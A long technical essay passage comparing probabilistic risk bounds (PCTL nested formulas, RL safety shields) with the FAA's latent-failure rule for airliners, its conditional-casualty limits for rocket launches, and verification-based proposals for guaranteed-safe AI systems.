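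Their solution is to keep an action available only if it has passed every test so far, so the action "left" is ruled out for good after it fails in round 2. But early estimates are often wrong, and a single bad one could permanently rule out a good action. Lee and colleagues therefore accumulate tests over longer and longer horizons instead of over rounds of learning. The risk over one step doesn't depend on any later policy, so the learner can calculate it reliably. It uses the result to choose a policy for calculating the risk over two steps, and so on. An action is allowed only if its estimated risk is within the limit at every horizon.

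In the example, the estimated risk of left is 0.7 over one or two steps and 0.847 over three or four. Over five steps it is 0.878, so the learner bans left and settles on right. The method only removes actions, and there are finitely many of them, so the set of allowed actions eventually stops changing. The method is sometimes more cautious than necessary, because its risk estimates can be too high and it never restores a banned action.

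Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on a grid beside a cliff, where half of all moves went in a random direction. With limits around 0.8, the ordinary method often wrongly estimated that its policy was safe, and its values had not settled after 50 iterations. The method with accumulated constraints had neither problem when run for 15 iterations with a horizon of 15 steps. The experiment was small and used a known model. Lee and colleagues leave the extension to agents without a model for future work.

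### States with no safe action

The main objection to bounding the risk from every reachable state is that some states have no safe action. In the controller's degraded state D, the risk over ten steps is 0.89. If the operator has no action that lowers it, no shield can reduce it to the required 0.001, and the bound gives no guidance about what to do in D.

Lee and colleagues reply that the agent should then take the least unsafe action. The limit still holds in every state where the policy's own risk is within it. In other states, the risk is guaranteed only to be as low as it can be given how the agent behaves in the safe states, which can be higher than the lowest possible risk. Suppose an agent escapes from a dangerous state with probability 0.9 and then takes the full 0.01 risk allowed in the safe state it reaches. Its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If it stayed fully cautious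 after escaping, its risk might be only 0.1.

Engineers can also narrow the set of states that the bound covers:

P≥1[G(harm ∨ exempt ∨ P≤p[F≤T harm])]

The limit then holds in every state not labelled "exempt". It also restricts the exempt states indirectly, because the risk in an ordinary state includes the chance of entering an exempt state and coming to harm there. For the controller, however, exempting D leaves only the start state and the safe state, so the formula requires no more than the initial-state bound. It requires more of a machine that repeatedly returns to normal operation, because the limit applies at each return.

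The strictest response is to forbid any action that could lead to a state with no safe action. If harm counts no matter when it occurs, a program can determine whether this is possible.

1. Calculate the lowest possible risk in each state, and delete every non-harm state where it exceeds p.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes, since losing an action can raise the lowest possible risk elsewhere.

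If the procedure does not delete the start state, the lowest-risk policy meets the bound in every state it can reach. Deleting the dangerous states is the only approach that preserves the whole guarantee, but it works only if the agent can avoid them. If a random fault can put the controller in D whatever the agent does, the procedure also deletes the start state, and no policy remains. An engineer might exempt the states that only faults can lead to and forbid the agent from choosing to enter other dangerous states.

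### Finding a policy for a nested formula

The deletion procedure works because, when harm has no deadline, a single policy minimises the risk in every state. This is no longer true when each state starts a fresh horizon of T steps. The safest action for the next ten steps may only postpone harm to the eleventh, and one step later that harm falls inside the new horizon. If the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the present state, a program can still try every policy, since 20 states with two actions each give about a million. But a policy with memory can do better, as with the agent in s1, and there are infinitely many such policies. Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm finds policies for some nested formulas, but no algorithm can do so for all of them.

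Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* that it is "highly undecidable" whether an MDP has a policy that makes a given PCTL formula true, when policies may depend on the whole history. No program can answer this question correctly in every case, and neither could an imaginary machine that could tell whether any ordinary program ever stops. This holds even for formulas built from "always" and "eventually" whose only probability conditions are equal to one, above zero and equal to 5/8. The theorem covers a whole family of formulas, so it does not show that the every-reachable-state bound is itself undecidable. That bound needs only an upper limit on a probability, not an exact value such as 5/8.

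A related question, open for about 30 years, was whether a program can tell if a PCTL formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some Markov chain makes it true. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that this is highly undecidable too, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always". Their proof turns a simple computer with two counters into a formula. States of the chain represent steps of the computation, and a pair of probabilities stores each counter's value. The formula is satisfiable if and only if the computer can run forever while returning infinitely often to certain instructions. It follows that no complete set of proof rules can exist for PCTL.

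Neither result prevents engineers from checking a given finite model. A satisfiability program would have to search all possible chains, including infinite ones, because some satisfiable formulas are true only in infinite chains (Chodil and Kučera, 2021, *The Satisfiability Problem for a Quantitative Fragment of PCTL*). A model checker receives one finite chain with fixed probabilities, so it always finishes, as it did for the controller. The guarded form of the every-reachable-state bound is trivially satisfiable, since a chain in which harm never happens makes it true. Finding a policy for a particular machine is the hard part, but once someone proposes a policy with finite memory, a program can check it.

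### Recent shields and the starting bound

Three shields published in 2025 and 2026 come with proofs about the starting bound, but none guarantees the every-reachable-state bound. Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) why even the starting bound is difficult to enforce one action at a time. The δ-shield, an established design, compares the risk of an action with the lowest possible risk in the same state, assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose an agent can take up to two optional risks of 0.1 before an unavoidable risk of 0.1 at the end of a run. The limit on the total risk is 0.2, and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest possible risk. Each optional risk alone raises the total from 0.1 to 0.19, so the shield allows both, but together they raise it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,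 which exceeds the limit.

A shield can prevent this by keeping a record of the risks the agent has taken, but a record of one run is not always enough. In another example from Heck and colleagues, chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmful choice and a safe one. With a starting limit of 0.5, a policy may make the harmful choice in either room but not in both. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in. If it allows the harmful choice in both rooms, a policy that makes that choice in both is certain to cause harm. If it blocks the harmful choice in one room, it interferes with a policy that makes that choice only there and is therefore within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can enforce the starting bound without interfering with some safe policies.

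They offer several compromises. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in the branches it didn't take, so it allows the harmful choice in both rooms. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches and blocks the choice in both. It guarantees the bound from the start state, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield. A *saturated* shield reserves the harmful choice for one room and can allow nothing more without becoming unsafe. They build shields that approach this ideal by adding permissions between episodes. Adding them during an episode could let a shield approve the harmful choice in whichever room the agent entered. An every-state limit of 0.5 avoids this dilemma, because the harmful choice has a risk of 1 in either room and the shield blocks it in both.

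In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give each state a safety level, the largest risk the agent may still take from there. The level at the start is p. When the agent acts, it assigns levels to the possible next states. The average of these levels, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the lowest possible risk from its state. The agent then meets the bound from the start state throughout training, if the designers know the probabilities relevant to safety. In tests with limits from 0.001 to 0.05, including a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states, the shielded agent stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two standard methods for constrained learning.

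*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar risk budget for agents that don't know these probabilities. Its shield uses a learned estimate of future cost to adjust how likely the agent is to choose each action. The agent may exceed the budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ here is the error in the estimate. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 allows an excess of about 0.01. The excess shrinks to zero as the estimate improves.

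Safety levels show how the starting bound permits a dangerous state. With p = 0.001, the agent can give the controller's degraded state D a level of 1 and the safe state a level of 0, because 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. Once in D, it may do anything. A designer could make the shield bound the risk from every state by capping the level of each non-harm state at p. Even the safest action in D has a risk far above 0.001, so D would have no permitted level and the shield would have to keep the agent out of it.

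## An airliner with an undetected failure

Parts of an airliner fail whatever the pilots do, so an airline cannot prevent every degraded state. For decades, regulators handled this by limiting the probability of disaster averaged over all flights. In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a limit for flights on which something has already failed without anyone noticing.

### Average risk and specific risk

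Under the rules for large airliners, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can show compliance, equates "extremely improbable" with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

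That figure is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the lifetime of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. It works like a bound from a start state that represents a flight picked at random. The first step of the chain determines what is already broken on that flight, with each possibility weighted by how often it occurs.

A *latent failure* is one that nobody detects when it occurs, so the airplane may fly many times before an inspection finds it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* proposal of December 2022 gives the example of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that took off in 1991 with a contaminated valve in the controls of a thrust reverser, a device that slows an airplane after landing. The contaminated valve and a short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and the airplane crashed, killing 223 people.

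The proposal distinguishes *average risk*, the risk on a typical flight, from *specific risk*, the risk on a flight where a particular condition, such as a latent failure, already exists. Suppose one flight in a million has a latent fault, and on those flights one further failure, with a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, would destroy the airplane. The average risk is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. But the people on an affected flight face a risk of 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the average and 100 times a limit of 10⁻⁵. On a five-hour flight, their chance of dying is about one in 200.

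### What the 2024 rule requires

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final version of the proposal, took effect on September 26, 2024. Its new paragraph, 14 CFR 25.1309(b)(5), applies where two failures together would cause a catastrophe and at least one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

- **Fault tolerance:** It is impractical to provide additional fault tolerance.
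- **Residual risk:** Given any single latent failure, the "residual average probability" of the catastrophe due to all subsequent active failures is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- **Latency:** For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

The fault-tolerance condition can rule out a design no matter how small its average risk is. If it is practical to add a monitor that reveals the hidden fault, or a backup that makes the second failure survivable, the manufacturer must add it. After the Lauda Air accident, the FAA required a third lock on the thrust reverser, so that two failures were no longer enough to cause the catastrophe.

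The residual-risk limit excludes designs in which the latent fault is very rare but makes the flight very dangerous when present. The latency limit excludes designs in which the airplane is often one failure away from catastrophe but that failure is very unlikely. The table shows how the limits apply to four simple designs, each with one latent and one active failure.

| Probability that the latent fault is present | Active failures per hour | Average risk per hour (limit 10⁻⁹) | Residual-risk limit (10⁻⁵) | Latency limit (1/1000) |
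|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹, passes | Fails | Passes |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹, passes | Passes | Fails |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸, fails | Passes | Passes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹, passes | Passes | Passes |

The third design is exactly at both new limits, but its average risk is ten times too high, so the average limit still matters.

To calculate the probability for the latency limit, the manufacturer multiplies the part's failure rate by the longest time the fault can stay hidden, usually the interval between inspections. If a part fails four times per million hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, the result is 0.004, which is too high. Inspecting it every 250 hours lowers this to 0.001. The 2024 rule also requires such inspections, previously only industry practice, where they are needed to prevent a dangerous failure condition.

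### An airplane that passes on average

The FAA's guidance includes an example of an imaginary system in which seven combinations of failures can cause the same catastrophe. The probabilities of the seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. An average flight lasts 2.5 hours, so the total is about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about 11% below the average limit.

Five of the combinations pair a latent failure with an active one, and three of them break the new rule. One exceeds the latency limit because it includes the part that mechanics inspect only every 1,000 hours. The other two share a latent failure that is present with a probability of only 10⁻⁵. Once it has occurred, either of two active failures would destroy the airplane, at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. The manufacturer has to add these rates, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the residual-risk limit. The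 guidance accepts up to twice the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁵, so this total is too high. Together, the two pairs contribute only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to the average.

### Where the numbers came from

The FAA justified the final rule by pointing out that its earlier regulations allowed it to certify an airplane with a latent failure that could cause an accident when combined with one other failure. The FAA's proposal also described latent failures that were found before a second failure could cause an accident. In one case, a switch that controlled a fire extinguisher had failed, which could have made an engine fire uncontrollable. In another, a brake in the system that extends the wing flaps had failed, and the pilots could have lost control if a driveshaft in the same system had then broken.

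Regulators had already imposed limits of this kind on individual projects, but inconsistently. The FAA (2006) therefore asked a working group of manufacturers and regulators to define specific risk and recommend a common standard. According to the group's April 2010 report, the limits on residual risk had ranged from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The group recommended new criteria for latent failures, but its members recorded seven dissenting opinions on the subject. The group identified no measurable safety benefit and saw consistency between systems and between regulators as the main gain.

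The group based both numbers on what existing airplanes could achieve, not on a calculation of how much risk a passenger should accept. It chose 10⁻⁵ because parts in systems with a backup typically fail about that often, and a stricter limit could have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. It chose 1/1000 because the probability of a latent failure between inspections very rarely exceeded that value in the safety analyses it examined. The group wanted the limit to be "on the order of" 1/1000, but the FAA and Transport Canada objected that this wording would defeat the purpose of a clear limit, and the FAA left the phrase out.

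On January 10, 2020, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, amended its standards for large airplanes (amendment 24) to include criteria based on the group's recommendations. The FAA describes its paragraph (b)(5) as matching the European one in structure and intent, with small differences in wording. For example, EASA uses "redundancy" where the FAA uses "fault tolerance". The FAA preferred the broader term because "redundancy" might suggest it was prescribing a particular design.

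Most of the organisations that commented on the FAA's proposal wanted it to be closer to the European rule, so that manufacturers would not have to prove the same design safe in two ways. Several changes followed:

- The proposal applied the 1/1000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the manufacturer showed that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures also had to occur. The FAA moved this wider limit into its guidance, as one way of showing that a manufacturer has kept the time a fault stays hidden to a minimum.
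- Garmin also obtained an exemption from the general duty to eliminate latent failures or minimise how long they last. It applies if the system would meet the ordinary probability limits even with the latent failure already present.
- Boeing suggested the phrase "residual average probability", which the FAA adopted. But Boeing also wanted to apply the 1/1000 limit to each latent failure separately, and here the FAA followed EASA and limited the sum. If an active failure could combine with any of five latent faults, each with a probability of 0.0005, the design would pass Boeing's version and fail the final one.

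Garmin questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of specific-risk limits for systems that had never been subject to them. The FAA replied that the extra cost would be minimal at most, because manufacturers already had to comply with the European rule.

### Comparison with the nested formula

The residual-risk limit is close to a nested formula that exempts most states:

P≥1[G(latent → P≤0.00001[F≤1h catastrophe])]

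Here "latent" is true when the airplane has one of the latent failures the rule covers, the arrow means "if … then", and the horizon is one hour. As with the every-reachable-state bound, it doesn't matter how rarely the airplane enters such a state.

The strict nested formula has no counterpart to the latency limit. A relaxed outer threshold limits the probability of *ever* entering a bad state, while the latency limit allows an airplane to enter the degraded state repeatedly, as long as each stay is short enough. For example, a part that fails four times per million hours and is inspected every 250 hours just meets the latency limit, but the chance that it fails at least once over 60,000 hours of flying is about 21%.

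The rule is also weaker than a bound on every state because it limits only a "residual average probability." The manufacturer assumes that the latent failure has occurred but may still average over typical flights. However, the FAA's guidance doesn't let the manufacturer average the risk over the whole flight if the failure condition matters only during a certain phase, such as landing.

The rule does not cover many dangerous states. In the guidance's hypothetical system, one combination consists of two latent failures and an active one. If both latent failures are present, the active failure alone would cause a catastrophe, and its rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is twice the residual-risk limit, but paragraph (b)(5) does not apply because the combination has three failures. The paragraph also does not apply if the crew would notice the first failure when it occurs. Treating that case differently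 makes practical sense because the crew can respond and mechanics can repair the part, while a latent failure may last for hundreds of flights.

### Why the limit is not 10⁻⁹ everywhere

On a flight with a latent failure, the FAA allows a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the average limit of 10⁻⁹. If the 10⁻⁹ limit applied to that flight too, the one remaining safeguard would have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single part. Showing 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, which 100 parts on test benches could complete in about four months.

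The FAA also does not normally accept that a catastrophe caused by a single failure is extremely improbable, however low its calculated probability. A limit of 10⁻⁹ after every latent failure would therefore rule out nearly all the designs that paragraph (b)(5) now regulates.

Adding backups would not solve the problem if the limit applied in every reachable state. Suppose three parts each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the airplane is safe as long as one of them works. After one failure, the chance that the other two both fail within the next hour is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But the airplane can reach a state in which two parts have failed, where the risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A state with only one working part remains reachable however many backups the designers add. Under the FAA's rule, by contrast, paragraph (b)(5) no longer applies to the combination once there is a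 third part, because the catastrophe then requires three failures.

The FAA sets an even looser limit for jammed flight controls. Manufacturers have generally been unable to show that jams are extremely improbable, so the FAA requires them to assume that a jam has happened. The combined probability of any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must then be at most 1/1000. This limit does not depend on how often controls jam, just as the risk in the controller's degraded mode did not depend on the probability of entering it. Pilots would have neither the time nor the altitude to recover from a jam immediately before touchdown, so the FAA exempts these jams if the manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as practical.

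## A rocket launch judged by each way it can fail

Rockets fail far more often than airliners. *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019) estimates that even the most reliable expendable rockets fail on about 1% of launches, and that new models from experienced manufacturers fail on about 30% of their first launches. The FAA, which also licenses commercial launches in the United States, therefore pays close attention to what a failure would do to people on the ground.

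It uses two measures. The *expected casualties* of a launch, written E_C, are the average number of people per launch who would be seriously injured or killed if the same launch took place many times. *Conditional expected casualties*, written CE_C, are the average number given that a particular failure has happened. Both measures are averages rather than probabilities, so they can exceed 1.

The main limits are in 14 CFR 450.101, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* that applies to launches and reentries. As of August 13, 2026, they were:

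- **Collective risk:** E_C for the public must be at most 10⁻⁴ per launch, counted from liftoff to orbit. This excludes people in aircraft and essential workers at neighbouring launch sites, who have separate limits.
- **Individual risk:** No member of the public may face a probability of more than 10⁻⁶ per launch of becoming a casualty.
- **High-consequence events:** CE_C must be at most 10⁻³ for "any reasonably foreseeable failure mode, in any significant period of flight". An operator can instead use flight abort or show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

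The conditional limit covers only *uncontrolled areas*, where neither the operator nor anyone working with it can control who is present.

### One failure, two verdicts

Suppose a rocket has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of veering towards a town, where the crash would cause five casualties on average. This failure mode adds 10⁻⁵ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the launch's expected casualties, which is half the collective limit. If the failure occurs, the expected number of casualties is 5, which is 5,000 times the conditional limit.

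The collective figure is a sum over failure modes and the times at which they can occur:

E_C = Σ Pr(failure) · CE_C(failure).

A low probability can therefore offset a terrible outcome, as it did for the controller's degraded mode. The p/q limit from that example also applies here. If the failures exclude one another and E_C is at most 10⁻⁴, failures that would each cause five or more expected casualties have a total probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, and failures that exceed the conditional limit of 10⁻³ can occur on up to one launch in ten.

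The collective limit is still needed alongside the conditional one. If a new rocket fails on 30% of launches and every failure has a CE_C of 0.0008, the rocket meets the conditional limit, but its expected casualties are 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the collective limit.

### Expected casualties and the chance of any casualty

When casualties are rare, the expected number of casualties is close to the probability of at least one. Wilde illustrates this with the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up over Texas in 2003 and scattered debris over an area with about 85 inhabitants per square mile. Given the breakup, the debris later recovered would be expected to cause 0.14 casualties and had a 0.13 probability of causing at least one. If all of the shuttle's mass had reached the ground, the figures would have been 0.36 and 0.30. The gap between the two figures widens as accidents with several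 casualties become more likely. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the probability of at least one casualty would have been between 0.89 and 0.98, and the most likely outcome would have been one or two casualties.

The probability of any casualty can never exceed the expected number, because an accident with casualties has at least one. If a failure meets the conditional limit, the chance that it hurts anyone in an uncontrolled area is therefore at most one in 1,000. In PCTL, that consequence is roughly

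P≥1[G(new failure → P≤0.001[F casualty])],

where "new failure" is true only when a foreseeable failure has just begun. The converse does not hold. A failure with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing 100 casualties satisfies the formula, but its CE_C is 0.01, ten times the limit.

### How operators calculate the figure

The FAA explains the calculation in guidance on the conditional limit, the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024). An operator divides the flight into intervals of one second or less and simulates each failure mode in each interval, with at least 300 trajectories. For each trajectory, it works out where the debris could land. In simplified form, the expected casualties from one group of similar fragments in one populated place are

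(number of fragments) × (chance that a fragment lands there) × (chance that it injures a given person there) × (number of people).

If 100 fragments each have a 1% chance of landing in a town of 1,000 people, and each one that lands there has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring any given resident, the expected number of injuries is 0.001. The operator adds up all groups of fragments and all populated places, then averages over the trajectories. The calculation leaves out any flight-abort system because it is used to determine whether the rocket needs one. The FAA asks for 75% confidence that the true figure is below the limit.

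Assessing risk over short intervals prevents a long average from hiding a brief danger. Suppose a failure would cause 0.05 expected casualties if it happened during the one second when the rocket threatens a town, and none if it happened during the other 99 seconds of that phase. If failure is equally likely at any time, the average over the phase is 0.0005, which is within the limit, but the figure for the dangerous second is 50 times the limit. A "significant" period need not be exactly one second, but it must be long enough for an abort or another safeguard to make a material difference.

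Some averaging remains within each failure mode. After losing thrust, for instance, a rocket may break up in the air or hit the ground intact. The FAA originally proposed a separate limit for each such response, but its final rule, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), limits only the average for the whole failure mode. If 5% of thrust failures end in an intact impact with 0.01 expected casualties, and the rest end in a breakup with 0.0001, the average is about 0.0006. The failure mode passes, although the intact impact has ten times the expected casualties that the original proposal would have allowed.

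A shortcut in the 2024 guidance could also hide rare outcomes, because it counts dangerous trajectories without accounting for how dangerous each one is. If fewer than 0.3% of the simulated trajectories have more than 10⁻⁵ expected casualties, the operator may treat the limit as met and stop. The FAA says that experience and analysis support its methods, but in principle a failure mode could pass this test even if 0.2% of its trajectories led to five casualties each, for an average of 0.01 casualties.

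### What an operator can do about a dangerous failure

The usual answer is flight abort, which means ending the flight in a controlled way, for example by cutting the thrust or blowing up the rocket before it reaches a populated area. How reliable the abort system must be depends on the conditional figure without it. The operator needs a highly reliable system if that figure is above 10⁻², and a less demanding standard is enough if it is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The FAA originally proposed, in *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), a required reliability of 0.999 for the higher tier and 0.975 for the lower one, each with 95% confidence.

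An operator that relies on an abort system usually has to keep the conditional figure for off-course failures below 10⁻², and the calculation must include the chance that the abort system fails. In the town example, if the system works 99.9% of the time and a successful abort hurts nobody, the conditional figure falls from 5 to 0.005. This meets the 10⁻² limit but is five times the limit for a rocket without an abort system. Operators can skip this calculation if a highly reliable system keeps all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas.

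They can also make the failure less harmful. SpaceX deliberately built a weak spot into the heat shielding of its Dragon capsule so that after a failed launch the capsule would break up instead of hitting the ground intact.

The remaining option, *demonstrated reliability*, lets a low probability of failure count again. The FAA compares the vehicle with aircraft it already allows to fly over cities. Small private aircraft and business jets have a fatal accident on about 7.8 flights in a million, and each accident kills an average of 0.01 people on the ground. For airliners, the figures are 0.78 flights in a million and about one person. The FAA draws a straight line between these two points on a logarithmic graph. By that line, a vehicle with a CE_C of 0.1 can fail on at most about 2.5 flights in a million.

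From one end of this line to the other, the conditional harm rises a hundredfold but the permitted probability falls only tenfold, so their product, the expected harm per flight, is ten times higher at the airliner end. The line therefore does not reflect an aversion to accidents with many victims.

In practice, rockets cannot yet use this option. To demonstrate a failure rate of eight in a million with only 50% confidence, an operator would need about 87,000 flights without a failure. The FAA expects that, at first, only aircraft carrying a rocket to its release point will qualify.

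### Why the FAA added a conditional limit

The FAA argued in 2020 that the collective and individual limits are "indifferent" to events with multiple casualties. If such an event is improbable enough, neither limit requires the operator to do anything about it, even if the event is a rocket setting off in the wrong direction at liftoff. The FAA also pointed out that an operator decides whether to abort only after something has gone wrong, when the failure's low initial probability no longer makes people safer.

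Another reason to use the conditional figure is that it largely avoids uncertainty about the probability of failure, which Wilde notes is typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. The FAA had used this reasoning in 2000, when it limited conditional expected casualties to 10⁻⁴ for unproven reusable rockets flying over people.

The new measure only partly addresses the concern about multiple casualties, because it is still an average. Given a failure, a one-in-1,000 chance of one casualty and a one-in-100,000 chance of 100 casualties both give a CE_C of 0.001. The FAA allows operators to use a *risk profile* instead, which shows the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The two cases would have different profiles, but a profile takes considerably more work to calculate.

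The thresholds come mainly from aviation. The 10⁻² figure matches the average number of people killed on the ground per fatal accident involving a small aircraft. The FAA set the threshold for needing any abort system at a tenth of that, 10⁻³.

### Industry's objections

Virgin Galactic and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association, argued that the collective limit should be enough to decide when a rocket needs an abort system. Like the initial-state bound, their approach has the merit of giving little weight to very improbable failures. A failure with probability 10⁻⁹ and a CE_C of 0.002 exceeds the conditional limit but adds almost nothing to expected casualties. The FAA replied that an analysis weighted by probability would leave operators without safeguards against rare disasters.

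Rocket Lab said that meeting the thresholds would be "nearly impossible" for any orbital rocket. The FAA commissioned the consultancy ACTA to study more than a dozen missions. For two rockets launched from outside the continental United States, the conditional figure was within the 10⁻³ limit, so they would no longer need the abort systems the old rules required. For ten rockets launched from within it, the new rule matched existing practice. One reentry operation was far above 10⁻² and would need changes or a waiver. The results support the FAA's claim that the rule would change little for most operators, but they do not refute Rocket Lab, because many rockets comply by using flight abort instead of meeting the 10⁻³ limit.

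Other companies objected to the method. Sierra Nevada said that it was not widely accepted, and the FAA answered that standards for US test ranges had included conditional risk since 2010. The FAA responded to complaints about cost and complexity by saying that operators already calculate CE_C as a step in calculating E_C. Several companies wanted the numbers moved into non-binding guidance. The FAA kept them in the rule for consistency, but it allowed operators to propose other measures that give equivalent protection.

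On March 12, 2026, the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, made up of industry and government representatives, recommended in its *Recommendation Report* (2026) that the FAA define "high consequence event" and amend the provision. It also asked for an immediate blanket waiver of the 10⁻³ requirement for reentry vehicles and for vehicles carried by aircraft. Five days later, the FAA (2026) announced that it would now license all launches and reentries under the 2020 rule, which had previously coexisted with older rules. The conditional limit is unchanged in the August 2026 text.

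### Which failures count

Unlike a four-state Markov chain, a real rocket has no list of all its reachable states, and a limit on literally every state would cover endless combinations of faults that are too improbable to analyse. The words "reasonably foreseeable" restrict the limit to failures that an operator can be expected to find.

According to the 2024 guidance, a failure is reasonably foreseeable if a methodical assessment of the entire system can identify it, even if its probability is very low. Brainstorming alone is not enough, so the operator must examine how each function could fail, without assuming that any safeguard will work. The assessment must also include failures that have occurred on similar vehicles. The guidance lists common ones, such as loss of thrust, guidance failure and a stage that does not separate.

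Boeing wanted to replace "reasonably foreseeable" with "credible". The FAA refused because it considered "credible" more prone to errors of judgement, whereas engineers can establish what is foreseeable using tools such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the faults that could combine to cause it. A numerical cut-off would be more precise, but whether a failure counted would depend on the same uncertain probabilities that the conditional measure is meant to avoid. The disadvantage of the FAA's approach is that the limit does not cover a failure that a careful assessment misses, even if that failure turns out to be likely.

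Even with a restricted list of failures, almost no launch could meet the limit if it also applied to every moment after a failure. Analysts usually model where debris may land with distributions that have no outer edge, so there is nearly always a tiny chance that a fragment will hit a person. The moment before such a hit is an "impact unavoidable" state, like the one in the model of the controller's rival. The FAA avoids this problem by applying the limit when the failure begins and averaging over everything that may follow.

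## A run-time guardrail for an AI system

Engineers can list a rocket's foreseeable failures because they know what each part is for, but nobody can write such a list for an AI system that accepts any text as input. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the situations the system will meet. Two proposals published in 2024 aim to quantify the risk despite these limits. In one, a verifier uses a model of the world to prove a bound on the system's behaviour. In the other, a guardrail estimates the risk of each action just before the system takes it.

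### A guarantee with no fixed starting point

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* establishes how well the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

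They suggest PCTL as one possible specification language and linear inequalities between reachability probabilities as another. Either can express a limit on the risk after a rare event. PCTL does so with the nested formula, while an inequality compares two probabilities calculated from the start. For the controller with the degraded mode D, the inequality

Pr(reach D, then harm) ≤ 0.001 · Pr(reach D)

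allows at most one in 1,000 of the runs that enter D to end in harm. The controller violates it, because every run that enters D eventually comes to harm. An engineer has to write a separate inequality for each state of concern, whereas the nested formula covers all of them at once.

In the formal definition in the paper's appendix, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of possible probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this number, which must lie in a permissible range.

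This definition does not specify which state the risk is measured from. The bound could apply to the T-step risk from one start state, or to the highest T-step risk from any state the system can reach before harm. For the controller, the first is 0.00087 and the second is 0.893. With a permissible range of 0 to 0.001, the controller is guaranteed safe under the first specification but not the second, so whoever writes the specification must choose between them. One of the paper's examples implies a choice: an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit for each sequence, not just on average over all customers.

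*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a research programme on such guarantees for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple objects to standard evaluations because they estimate an average over a finite set of test questions. He would prefer a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p for every plausible initial condition of the environment. That guarantee rules out averaging a dangerous starting point with safe ones, but it still allows a dangerous mode that arises only later, so the controller would pass.

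The same document describes conditional guarantees of the form "if A is true at one time, then the probability that B is true at a later time lies within a given range". An engineer could get the every-reachable-state bound by applying such a guarantee to each reachable non-harm state s, with A as "the system is in state s" and B as "harm has occurred within T steps".

### When the world model is wrong

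A proof about a world model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error in a footnote. If a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, this is about 0.99.

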